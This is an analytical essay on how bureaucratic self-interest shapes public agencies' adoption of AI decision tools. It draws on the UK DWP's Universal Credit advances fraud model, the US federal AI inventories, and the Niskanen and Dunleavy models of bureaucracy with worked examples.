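# Institutional self-interest and the adoption of AI in public administration

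## Who decides when a public agency adopts AI

Public agencies, such as tax authorities, benefits offices and police departments, carry out government policy. Many now use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a benefit, who faces an audit and who comes under investigation. Formally, the head of the agency decides whether to adopt such a tool. In practice, ministers, budget officials, staff, unions, suppliers and auditors can push for it, fund it or delay it, and most of them stand to gain or lose from the outcome. Scholars of government have debated since the 1960s how much those gains and losses explain what agencies do.

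One British case shows how many people are involved in a decision to adopt AI. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people with low or no earnings. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. After DWP opened online applications for advances, the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, found a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026). Officials responded with new controls, including a machine learning model that scores requests for their risk of fraud. Trendall dates the model's launch to 2021, while the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* dates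 its use from May 2022.

DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the process. The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests and uses the details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests with a high score go straight to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Some randomly chosen requests go to the same staff as a control group. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. Officials describe this as a guard against human bias. Claimants who are refused can appeal or apply again.

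The model is about three times as effective as the random sample at finding risky requests, judged by what staff then decided. But Sir Peter Schofield, permanent secretary at DWP, told MPs by letter that it had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through some 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is at most about £700 a request. Schofield credited the wider set of controls with preventing much more. DWP officials did not tell Trendall's publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool.

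### Who has a stake

Schofield heads the agency and answers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for its spending. Auditors have qualified their opinion on the regularity of the department's accounts for 37 years running, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so any control that visibly lowers fraud helps a permanent secretary. Ministers have committed to £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31, with up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff, according to Lilian Greenwood, who answered for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The Treasury, Britain's budget office, has an interest in those savings because DWP has received £6.7 billion of earmarked funding for fraud and error work covering 2020–21 to 2028–29.

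The head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service owns the tool, and a model that works gives that manager results to show at budget time. Caseworkers receive the referrals, so a poor model makes them spend hours checking honest people. Their union has been campaigning about staffing levels. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) describes a union report that links understaffing to inappropriate sanctions and poor support. The union is arguing for more posts, so it has reason to ask whether screening software will help existing staff or be used instead of hiring more.

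The advances model has no outside supplier, which would be less common in the United States. The Brookings report *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in about 63 per cent of the roughly 1,600 federal uses for which agencies disclosed the origin, and in 72 per cent of those in full use. A supplier earns most when a trial becomes a permanent system. Auditors gain nothing from adoption itself, but they need access to the tool and the skill to judge it.

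Claimants have the least say in these decisions, although they have the most to lose. Those whom the model flags and staff then approve wait a median of one day longer than those whose requests go through automatically. Trendall reports that the department's own fairness analysis found that the model referred people aged 35 and over more often than younger people, although staff were less likely to find those referrals correct. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the two groups at equivalent rates. Officials accepted that the model was working less well than they expected and promised to retrain it, but kept it running.

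### Incentives, information and discretion

Public choice theory, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to develop, assumes that officials and politicians respond to incentives like anyone else. They care about pay, promotion, workload and the survival of their unit, as well as whatever they believe about the public good. A fraud manager can sincerely want honest claimants to get their money on time and still prefer a fraud control that earns credit with the Treasury to one that nobody notices. The theory's weakness is that a determined reader can find self-interest behind almost anything an official does. To test it fairly, researchers have to specify beforehand which tools a self-interested agency would adopt and which it would refuse.

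In a principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Here the agent is the public agency, and the principal is its sponsor, the legislature or ministry that grants its budget. The sponsor's members know what they granted and what the agency reports, but they rarely know what a check costs or how much fraud the staff would have caught without it.

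DWP's public record for the advances model, for example, says that flagged requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly chosen ones, but gives neither the sum saved nor the share of flagged requests that proved fraudulent. If 2 in every 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6 in every 100 flagged requests would be, and 94 honest people would have come under suspicion. If the starting rate were 7 in 100, about 21 in every 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent. Officials estimate fraud and error in advances at anywhere from nothing to £60 million on £0.8 billion paid out, so the published figures are consistent with either rate. Trendall counts 17 fields of the record that officials also withheld, under an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Fraudsters might well exploit such details, but outsiders cannot check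 whether the exemption justifies every omission. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, warned Trendall of departments "marking their own homework".

Members of Parliament face the same difficulty. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Greenwood replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The reply is compatible with the advances model, which sends requests to staff for a check before payment, but it relies heavily on the word "directly".

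Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case by judgement within the rules. DWP previously required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Employees still decide the cases that reach them, but which cases reach them now depends partly on the people who built the model and the risk cut-off they chose. Some of the judgement has moved from the front line to a specialist unit, though the rules on who qualifies for an advance need not have changed.

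### Decision tools, office tools and pilots

An AI decision tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides in individual cases. The advances model is one because it scores requests, whereas a writing assistant that tidies an official's emails is an office tool. The distinction has little to do with technical sophistication. A simple classifier that decides whose payment to delay can matter more to a claimant than a far more capable chatbot used by a caseworker.

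American reporting rules make a similar distinction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, lists twenty common uses that agencies may report collectively, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings, sorting email and booking travel. The distinction is not always clear, since drafting a refusal letter is close to making the refusal itself. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore requires agencies to list separately any use they judge to be "high-impact", broadly one that is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people.

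A pilot also differs from a system in use. The OMB guidance lists four stages: pre-deployment, when an agency is developing or buying the tool; pilot, a limited test; deployed; and retired. In Britain, the National Audit Office found in 2025 that DWP had deployed one machine learning model and had four others in development and testing. DWP is now testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks for both underpayment and overpayment.

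The reviews saved an estimated £581 million between 2022–23 and 2024–25, but in 2024–25 staff found errors in only 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed, against an expected 24 per cent. Better selection would raise that share, so its appeal to the department is clear. A trial, however, commits the department to little. *DWP's approach to innovation*, published by the National Audit Office in October 2026, found that officials pilot and refine new methods before scaling them, though they could apply good practice more consistently. Counting pilots as adoption would therefore mistake interest for commitment, which matters for the American figures.

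### The US inventories

Federal agencies in the United States must list their uses of AI every year. Each entry is a use case, meaning one reported application of AI to one task. An executive order late in the first Trump administration started the practice, and Congress later wrote it into law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that agencies prepare the lists themselves, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the instructions and reviews the submissions. OMB then publishes a combined file. Although all of it is self-reported, no other government data of this kind covers so many agencies in such detail.

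The rules for these lists exempt the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also remove sensitive entries or details from the public version where the law permits, but not to avoid embarrassment. Brookings notes that the lists also leave out AI projects run through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration launched in early 2025. This omission is a problem for studying who drives adoption, because those projects came from the political leadership and not from the agencies' own staff.

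The remaining entries vary in quality. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Agencies still apply different standards. Brookings found that some had listed statistical programming languages as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others had not.

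With those cautions, the totals have risen steeply. Brookings counts 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, when five large agencies had just over half of them. The 2023 figure is an uncertain baseline, since a separate GAO count had found about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, only about 200 of them in operation. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 total as 3,611 and reports a rise of 105 per cent in a year, based on an uncorrected 2024 figure of 1,757. Brookings puts the rise at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130.

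Even the lower figure overstates how much agencies' use of AI changed. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the jump reflected new reporting of research projects, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, the rise is roughly 50 per cent. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, said the rise probably reflected both better reporting and real growth, as well as NASA's entries.

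The totals also include systems at different stages. Agencies have already retired about 9 per cent of the systems listed in 2025, and where they state the stage, nearly 60 per cent of use cases are in pilot or not yet deployed. Perhaps a third of the 3,611 are therefore in regular use, and these include scientific and office software as well as tools that affect someone's benefits, audit or investigation.

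### Two questions, four views

How far do the interests of agencies, their staff and the politicians who oversee them explain which agencies adopt or resist AI decision tools, and how they do so? Can the auditors, legislators and others who check agencies keep up?

There are four competing views on who decides when a public agency adopts AI, and a single case such as the advances model fits all of them. The first is that agencies protect their budgets and staff, so they welcome tools that bring in money and resist tools that eliminate posts. The second is that officials adopt whatever strengthens their own position, even when the budget does not grow. The third is that politicians and central offices decide, and agencies carry out their orders with more or less enthusiasm. The fourth is that capacity matters more than self-interest, so agencies with money, usable data and skilled people adopt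 AI, and many of the others would if they could.

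## The view that agencies protect their budgets and staff

Most arguments that agencies guard their budgets go back to William Niskanen, an economist who had worked as an analyst at the RAND Corporation and the Defense Department. Welfare economists of the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an obituary by a former student. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), Niskanen assumed instead that agency heads seek the largest budget their sponsor will grant. Economists call this the budget-maximising model.

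Agency heads want salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage and an agency that is easy to run, among other things. Niskanen argued that all of these increase with the budget. Budget growth matters even to officials who care little about money, because they need funds to change anything.

An AI decision tool that does some of the work of caseworkers makes each case cheaper to handle. In the model, a budget-minded agency would not necessarily refuse such a tool, even though cheaper work seems to justify a smaller budget. Its choice depends on who knows the cost of handling a case.

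### How the model works

Suppose the sponsor values Q units of an agency's output, such as benefit claims decided, at aQ − bQ², where a reflects how much the sponsor values the early units and b how quickly the value of further units falls. With a = 100 and b = 1, the sponsor would pay up to 900 for 10 units and up to 2,500 for 50. Output beyond 50 units reduces the total value. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe 1983) uses this form of the theory, while Niskanen's own equation has b/2 in place of b.

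Each unit costs the agency c to produce. Niskanen let the unit cost rise with output, but a constant cost simplifies the arithmetic.

A firm sells its product at a price per unit, whereas an agency promises a year's output in exchange for a year's budget. Only the agency knows its costs, so the sponsor cannot tell how much a smaller programme would cost. The agency can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set output for a set budget. The sponsor accepts any offer worth at least the budget requested.

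The agency looks for the output that brings the largest budget, provided that the budget covers the cost. The result depends on c:

- If c is below a/2, the agency offers a/2b units, the amount for which the sponsor will pay most. The budget exceeds the cost, and the agency keeps the difference.
- If c is above a/2, the agency cannot afford to produce that much. It offers (a − c)/b units, the largest amount whose value to the sponsor still covers the cost, and spends the whole budget on producing them.

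Either way, the sponsor pays the full value of the output and gains nothing. A sponsor who knew c and could dictate terms would buy only (a − c)/2b units, because each further unit costs more than it is worth.

### When AI cuts the cost

With a = 100 and b = 1 again, and a unit cost of 60, the agency offers 40 units for 2,400. This equals both the output's value to the sponsor (100 × 40 − 40²) and the cost of producing it (60 × 40).

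An AI tool then cuts the unit cost to 40, and only the agency knows. The agency offers 50 units for 2,500. Production costs 2,000, which leaves 500 of slack, the part of a budget or of staff time that an agency does not need to produce its output. If the sponsor learns the new cost and takes control, it buys 30 units for 1,200, and the agency loses more than half its budget.

| Situation | Unit cost | Output | Budget | Slack | Sponsor's net gain |
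|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, agency makes the offer | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| After AI, only the agency knows the cost | 40 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 | 0 |
| After AI, sponsor knows the cost and decides | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 0 | 900 |

The agency loses only when the sponsor finds out what the work costs. A sponsor who had known the old cost of 60 would also have spent 1,200, for 20 units. The model therefore predicts that agencies will resist revealing their costs, not that they will resist cheaper technology.

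Adoption, though, raises the budget by only 100, or about 4 per cent, while disclosure would cut the new budget by 1,300. If the tool introduced a risk of disclosure, an agency that cared only about its budget would adopt the tool only if it estimated that risk at below 1 in 13. Software often records every case it handles, and a supplier may bill by the case, so the tool may also create records that show the lower cost.

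Tools that make the sponsor value an agency's output more highly raise the budget far more than tools that cut costs. If a system led the sponsor to value output at 110Q − Q² instead of 100Q − Q², with the unit cost still at 60, the agency could offer 50 units for a budget of 3,000, which is 25 per cent larger. Niskanen expected agencies to put a good deal of effort into promotion for this reason. By the same logic, an agency gains more from a fraud detector that impresses ministers than from software that decides the same claims at two-thirds of the cost.

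An agency's circumstances also affect how much it wants to cut costs. Niskanen expected new agencies, and those whose costs are rising, to look hard for savings, because lower costs let them produce more and so obtain a larger budget. He expected older agencies and those with fast-growing demand to be indifferent, since lower costs no longer bring them more money. This implies that financially squeezed agencies adopt cost-cutting AI tools sooner than comfortable ones. The view that adoption depends on capacity implies the opposite, so evidence on which agencies adopt first could help decide between the two views.

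### Slack

Weimer recalls that Niskanen was unhappy with one result of this model. In the most common case, where the budget only just covers the cost, the agency produces too much but wastes nothing. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger addressed this in 1974 by arguing that officials want slack rather than a large budget for its own sake. Niskanen's *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975) adopted this idea and made officials' income and perks depend on both output and slack.

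Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* reaches the same conclusion by comparing two government posts. The first has a budget of $10 million, but the official must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for the official, a secretary and the office rent. Few people would choose it over the second, which has a budget of $1 million and no duties.

Civil service rules stop officials from keeping budget slack as pay. According to Weimer, they take it instead as perks, including the easier job of managing staff who are not all fully occupied. They also have a reason to hide it, since a sponsor who sees it may refuse next year's budget request. Time that staff save in AI trials is this kind of slack until someone cuts the budget to match.

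In the worked example, an agency that wants only slack asks 1,600 for 20 units when the unit cost is 60, and keeps 400. Once AI has cut the unit cost to 40, it asks 2,100 for 30 units and keeps 900. This gain of 500 is a much stronger reason to adopt AI than the extra 100 a budget-maximiser receives. The agency produces exactly the 30 units an informed sponsor would order, but charges 2,100 for them instead of 1,200.

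Such an agency would adopt AI quietly and report few savings. DWP has not said whether its advances model has paid for itself, which fits this pattern. Its silence would be equally consistent with nobody in the department having worked out the answer. Niskanen allowed for that too, writing that an agency with slack has "no incentive to either know or reveal its minimum cost function".

Economists have disagreed about how much slack modern agencies have. Public services rely heavily on labour, and their productivity tends to grow more slowly than the private sector's, so they become relatively more expensive over time, an effect known as Baumol's disease. In 1984 John Cullis and Philip Jones reasoned that these rising costs would gradually use up any slack and leave modern agencies efficient. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, argued that growing national income matters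 more. Richer sponsors tolerate more slack, because slack is a small part of the total budget. In Wyckoff's example, raising the salaries of America's top military chiefs by 10 per cent is much easier than raising the whole Pentagon budget by 10 per cent.

Both arguments assumed that public services would keep getting relatively more expensive. If AI makes casework cheaper, even Cullis and Jones's reasoning leads to more slack, as in the worked example when the unit cost falls from 60 to 40.

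### A model of AI adoption

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, extend this tradition to AI. They model an agency director and a political overseer, who stands for elected politicians or their appointees. The director chooses the number of routine staff (L), the number of expert staff (E) and the amount of AI (A). With the notation slightly simplified, the director tries to maximise:

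B(L + E + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

B is the value the director places on running a larger organisation. It grows more slowly as the agency expands, because larger agencies attract more audits and find further growth harder to justify. Q is output, and α is the weight the director gives to performance. C is the cost of staff and technology. P(A) is the political backlash against AI, such as hostile press coverage or legislative scrutiny, and it rises faster as the use of AI spreads.

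The parameter θ (theta) measures how much AI, like headcount, helps an agency justify its budget. If θ is zero, the sponsor looks only at staff numbers, and a system that replaces 20 clerks makes the agency look 20 posts smaller. The system would have to count for as much as those 20 posts to leave the agency looking the same size, so a tool that takes over more work needs more credit from the sponsor. A budget office that judges agencies by headcount would therefore discourage the tools that could save the most. Pieroni and Rossello Roig predict that adoption speeds up as θ rises.

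In the model, AI can replace routine staff directly, while it makes each expert more productive. Civil service rules, union agreements and political promises set staffing floors, which are minimum numbers of routine and expert staff. The overseer moves first and sets the floors, the budget and a ceiling on AI. The director then makes the best of those limits. Pieroni and Rossello Roig derive four propositions:

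- Where an agency has more routine staff than the floor requires and still has routine work to spare, more AI means fewer routine staff.
- Where the budget allows and the agency has more experts than the floor requires, more AI means more expert staff.
- Where the floor prevents cuts to routine staff but expert numbers can grow, the median salary rises relative to the average. They call this wage compression.
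- The overseer allows AI only if β × (extra output) − γ × (extra cost) is greater than R′(0) + J′(0).

In the last of these, β is the political reward for better services and γ is the political penalty for spending. R′(0) is the opposition that the first step in adopting AI provokes from unions, professional associations and civil liberties groups. J′(0) is the political damage from the first visible change in staff numbers. Overseers can therefore be expected to delay adoption before elections, when staffing changes are most sensitive, and to hold back where unions are strong. Tight public finances encourage adoption if AI lowers total costs and discourage it if AI raises them.

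Job protection has mixed effects on AI adoption. Requiring an agency to keep a higher minimum number of routine staff leaves less work for AI to take over, so the agency's director tends to want less of it. But job guarantees also reduce opposition to AI, which may persuade the agency's overseer to allow it. An agency that is short of money and cannot cut staff may even adopt AI faster, because AI is politically easier to obtain than new posts.

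The model leaves out the secrecy on which Niskanen's result depends. In the basic version, the overseer knows the costs and can predict the director's response, so the director has no private information. The model is useful for thinking about protected jobs and political timing, but it doesn't help much to explain why agencies publish so little about what their tools cost.

### Evidence from US staffing records

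Pieroni and Rossello Roig compare the theory with employment records for US federal agencies over 23 quarters, from early 2019 to late 2024. They use existing scores that rate each occupation's exposure to AI by matching what AI can do with the tasks of the job. An agency's exposure is the average score of its staff. They check whether an agency's mix of staff changes in the same quarter as its exposure.

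A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure is associated with a fall of 1.42 percentage points in the share of routine staff (administrative, clerical and blue-collar workers) and a rise of 1.50 points in the share of expert staff (professional and technical workers). These estimates come from the analysis with the most statistical controls, and simpler versions give larger ones. The median salary also moves slightly closer to the average. The staffing results hold with a different set of exposure scores, but the expert result reverses if experts are defined as the best-paid quarter of staff. Pieroni and Rossello Roig attribute this reversal to the number of managers in that group.

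They say that none of this measures the use of AI. The occupation scores never change, so an agency's exposure can rise only when its mix of occupations changes. If an agency has 60 clerks who score 0.2 and 40 analysts who score 0.8, its average is 0.44. If five clerks retire and the agency hires five analysts, the average rises to 0.47, the routine share falls by five points and the expert share rises by five, even if the agency has no AI systems.

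Pieroni and Rossello Roig point out that the exposure scores and the staff categories come from separate sources, which limits the overlap between them. Even so, one retirement and one new hire can move all three figures at once. In the results, some federal agencies shifted from routine to professional jobs, but outsourcing, reorganisation or ordinary office software could have caused much of that shift.

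Shares alone also cannot show whether agencies protected their routine staff. The routine share falls whether an agency replaces clerks or keeps every clerk and hires more experts. A supporter of the budget-protection view would expect the second pattern. The records also end before the sharp rise in AI use that agencies reported for 2025.

### Pay hardly follows budgets

If officials wanted bigger budgets to earn more, salaries should rise as agencies grow. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this with a random sample of white-collar federal employees and found no significant positive link between agency growth and salaries. Civil service rules protect most federal employees from changes in their agency's staffing and funding.

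In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) accepted the evidence and, after more than two decades, called the original theory incomplete and to a considerable extent wrong. Niskanen suggested that years as a defence analyst might have distorted it. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so its budget matters a great deal to them, while civilian officials can move to other agencies. Niskanen now made slack the main goal and treated officials devoted to their agency's output, whom the economist Anthony Downs had called zealots, as a special case. Niskanen thought zealots usually lose because other officials and politicians benefit from spending the slack elsewhere.

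Slack brings officials comfort and extra staff even if it doesn't raise their salaries, which answers the objection about pay. But slack is much harder to observe than a budget. Weimer describes the evidence on Niskanen's model as mixed and notes that including officials' perks makes the theory even harder to test. An agency that hides the savings from an AI tool looks the same from outside as one whose tool saved nothing, though an auditor could tell them apart by measuring the cost per case before and after adoption.

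The finding on pay also weakens the case that directors will resist AI to save posts. A director whose salary does not depend on headcount loses less when a tool makes some posts unnecessary, though the staff who hold those posts still have much to lose.

### Sponsors who monitor

In the 1968 model, the sponsor tells the agency how much it would pay for each level of output and then lets the agency choose. Miller and Moe considered this passivity irrational and pointed out that the legislature makes the final decision in real budgeting. In their version, a legislative committee pays a fixed price per unit and decides how much to buy.

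The outcome then depends on who reveals information first. With the numbers from the worked example and a unit cost of 40, if the committee first announces how much it would buy at each price, a budget-maximising agency charges 50, the price that brings in the most money, and sells 25 units for 1,250. The agency has 250 of slack, and the committee gains 625. An agency that wanted only slack would charge 70 and sell 15 units, which helps explain why Niskanen later concluded that agencies might produce too little.

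If the committee hides its preferences and asks the agency how much it would supply at each price, an agency that wants the largest budget has no reason to refuse any price that covers its costs. It turns down only prices below 40, which reveals its true cost per unit, and the committee buys 30 units for 1,200. Miller and Moe concluded that how legislatures organise themselves affects the size of government more than budget-maximising officials do.

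Legislatures find it hard to hide what they are willing to pay, because last year's budget is public. Committees may also want more of an agency's output than the legislature as a whole does, which gives them little reason to bargain hard. Miller and Moe doubted that this was typical, since studies of the US Congress had found its budget committees rather frugal.

Niskanen had actively monitored budgets for the president and agreed that real sponsors are not passive, but he argued that they have too little reason to eliminate slack. A legislator who spends weeks examining an agency's costs gets only a small share of the savings. Legislators do better by threatening closer scrutiny and accepting a share of the slack, such as contracts and jobs for their own districts, in return for letting the agency spend the rest as it likes.

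Wyckoff adds that monitoring takes time and money, so a sensible sponsor stops when the next check would cost more than it saves. As budgets and slack grow, a given percentage rise in slack hurts the sponsor less than the same percentage rise in the budget, so sponsors increasingly watch total spending. Such a sponsor would give little attention to an AI tool that makes the work easier but leaves total spending unchanged. Sponsors may not even know which tools exist, let alone what they save, given the gaps that GAO found in agencies' AI inventories.

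### Testing the theory outside the United States

Niskanen suggested comparing public agencies with private firms that do similar work, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies, and researchers later made many such comparisons. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, describe a 1977 survey that found public producers less efficient in most of the activities it covered. But another researcher reviewed the same studies and found that competition explained the differences better than public or private ownership. Overproduction is even harder to test because agencies do not sell their output, so nobody can directly observe how much of it the public wants.

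The theory also fits some countries better than others. In Britain, according to the economist Alan Peacock, the closest equivalent to Niskanen's bureaucrat is the minister in charge of a department, who negotiates its budget with the Chancellor and can appeal to the Cabinet. A minister may want different things from a career official. For example, when DWP's ministers promise billions in savings from reducing fraud and error, they publicly commit the department to results that a slack-seeking official would rather not disclose.

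An agency also has more than one decision-maker. According to Dollery and Hamburger's summary, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argues that a bigger budget benefits many people in an agency, while a few senior officials do most of the work to win it. Those officials gain relatively little from the extra money, and in Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model they instead seek small, high-status units with interesting work.

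## The view that officials adopt what strengthens their position

Dunleavy set out to refute public choice accounts of bureaucracy but, according to Dollery and Hamburger, produced one of his own. His *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) describes senior officials as preferring work close to ministers and policy, with wide discretion and few layers of hierarchy, and as disliking routine management.

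An official can get such a job by applying for one, or by remaking the agency. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, list the methods Dunleavy had in mind. Senior officials can reorganise their agency, change its working practices, redefine its dealings with outside partners, compete with other agencies, or pass troublesome low-level work to contractors and subordinate bodies. Dunleavy was writing before AI decision tools, but software that sorts benefit claims also relieves senior officials of troublesome work. Under this theory an agency head might welcome a smaller agency, which Niskanen's original model rules out.

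### Three budgets and eight kinds of agency

Dunleavy distinguished three budgets within an agency, each of which includes the one before. The core budget pays for the agency's own operations, mainly salaries and offices. The bureau budget adds the other money for which the agency is directly responsible, such as the benefits it pays to claimants. The programme budget adds money that the agency supervises but passes to other public bodies.

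Most of the benefits an official might get from a bigger budget come from the core budget. The effort of winning the money and the scrutiny that follows relate mostly to the programme budget. Senior staff therefore have more reason to seek growth when the core budget is a large share of the agency's total budget. Dunleavy identified eight types of agency on this basis.

| Type of agency | What it does | Core budget as a share of programme budget |
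|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Produces a service with its own staff | Large |
| Regulatory | Controls what people, firms or other agencies do | Large, though the sum may be small |
| Taxing | Collects revenue | Large |
| Trading | Sells goods or services | Usually large |
| Servicing | Supplies other public bodies without charge | Usually large |
| Transfer | Pays money to people or firms | Very small |
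| Contracts | Lets and manages contracts with firms | Small |
| Control | Channels money to other public bodies | Small |

Dunleavy expected officials to maximise budgets, if they did so at all, mainly in agencies with a large core budget. Elsewhere, he expected senior officials to focus on reshaping their agency rather than increasing its total budget.

### Who gains when a benefits agency adopts AI

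Suppose a benefits agency has a programme budget of £10.5 billion. It passes £500 million to local councils and pays £9.7 billion to claimants. The remaining £300 million is its core budget, which pays for 6,000 staff at £50,000 each, including office costs. About 5,400 are caseworkers, 500 are line managers, and 100 are senior officials and their advisers.

If ministers raise benefit rates by 5 per cent, the agency pays out another £485 million. Its senior officials have to argue for the money and account for it, but the agency handles the same number of claims and gains no posts. The officials therefore have little reason to fight for this kind of growth.

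Suppose a supplier offers two tools. One decides routine claims, which lets the agency cut 1,100 caseworkers and 100 line managers. The other looks for fraud and error, and stops 1 per cent of payments to claimants. Each costs £15 million a year and needs 100 new analysts. The fraud tool also needs 200 investigators to check the claims it flags.

| Situation | Core budget | Programme budget | Posts |
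|---|---|---|---|
| Today | £300 million | £10,500 million | 6,000 |
| Software decides routine claims | £260 million | £10,460 million | 4,900 |
| Software looks for fraud and error | £330 million | £10,433 million | 6,300 |

Dunleavy's senior official would want both tools. The first cuts the core budget by 13 per cent but the programme budget by only 0.4 per cent, so the agency remains about as important as before, with fewer people to manage and a new specialist unit. Caseworkers and line managers would oppose this tool because it eliminates their jobs. Few people inside the agency have reason to oppose the fraud tool, which creates posts and produces a saving for ministers to announce. Its burden falls on claimants, some of whom will be checked despite having done nothing wrong.

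An agency head who wanted the largest core budget would take only the fraud tool. Both theories therefore predict enthusiasm for fraud detection, so we learn little about which is right when a benefits agency adopts it. Evidence that senior officials push for software that shrinks their own workforce would favour Dunleavy's theory.

The model also suggests that agencies which pay out money will automate casework more willingly than agencies that deliver a service themselves. In a prison service with a core budget of £300 million and a programme budget of £320 million, the same £40 million cut would remove an eighth of the total budget, so its leaders would find the cut harder to accept than the leaders of a paying agency would.

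### The test in Whitehall

Britain tried something similar with subordinate bodies instead of software. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government began the Next Steps programme, which moved much of departments' day-to-day work, such as paying benefits and running prisons, into executive agencies. These stayed inside central government, but each had its own budget, a chief executive who answered for its performance, and targets set by its parent department. By 2001 there were 126 agencies.

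James (2003), in *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*, compared two explanations for the creation of executive agencies. In the official account, ministers judged that agencies would serve the public better, and civil servants carried out the plan. In the bureau-shaping account, ministers were dissatisfied with how little attention senior officials paid to management, and the officials preferred passing operational work to someone else over becoming hands-on managers. James gave ministers a larger part than Dunleavy had.

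The evidence in James's concluding chapter, *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*, mostly favours the bureau-shaping account. The official account implied that about 95 per cent of civil servants would move to agencies, and the bureau-shaping account implied between half and three-quarters. The figure in 2001 was 57 per cent. On average, 70 per cent of a department's senior officials ended up in the parent department, which did most of the policy work. Administrative spending across central government rose by 17 per cent in real terms between 1988 and 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a reform that ministers designed to save money.

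These figures are better evidence of the outcome than of officials' motives. Half to three-quarters is a wide range, which makes it easy to hit, and any reform that separated policy from delivery would leave most senior policy officials at headquarters, whether or not they had wanted it.

Between 1996 and 1998, Marsh and colleagues interviewed 77 current and former senior civil servants from four departments, including the Home Office and the Department of Social Security. Most had held one of the top two grades. The sample includes the people Dunleavy thought best able to reshape their departments, though it does not represent the whole senior civil service.

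Officials' preferences varied more than the model assumes. Some preferred policy work, others management, and others a mixture. One permanent secretary reported spending about half the working week on policy before the reform and less than 30 per cent after it, and welcomed the change. Officials several grades lower already did much of the detailed policy work.

None of the interviewees thought the initiative had come from the civil service, though they all acknowledged the role of Peter Kemp, the official who ran the programme with the Prime Minister's backing. Kemp recalled that Whitehall had received the original report with "a dull thud". Career officials in the Home Office disliked the plan to make the Prison Service an agency because they would lose posts there and their say in how it was run, whereas officials who wanted to be rid of routine management should have welcomed it.

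The reform did not give permanent secretaries more policy work either. No interviewee thought their policy role had grown, while over 80 per cent thought their management role had. One said that much of the job was now getting the agencies' chief executives to agree with one another. Marsh and colleagues accept that officials may have miscalculated the result, but found that many had suspected it.

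The finding most relevant to AI is that officials remain responsible for cases they hand to a contractor or a model. The head of a benefits agency who buys a claims system still has to manage the supplier, explain the system's mistakes to Parliament and deal with the appeals. Officials who adopt AI to avoid management work may therefore end up doing more of it.

Scholars also disagreed about how much weight the interviews deserve. Milton Friedman had once compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions to asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. James used interviews but checked what officials said against what they did, including where they chose to work, because people who ran a reform have reasons to present it well. Dowding and James then criticised the interview study in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004). In *Understanding and explaining civil service reform* (2004),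 Marsh, Richards and Smith welcomed some of the criticisms but replied that Dowding and James were ignoring evidence because they defined acceptable data too narrowly.

The interviews are good evidence of how officials spent their time but weaker evidence of why they went along with the reform. The two sides are closer on the main point than the argument suggests, since both accept that politicians started the process. James adds that officials then steered it towards a form they found acceptable, a claim that is more modest and more plausible than Dunleavy's.

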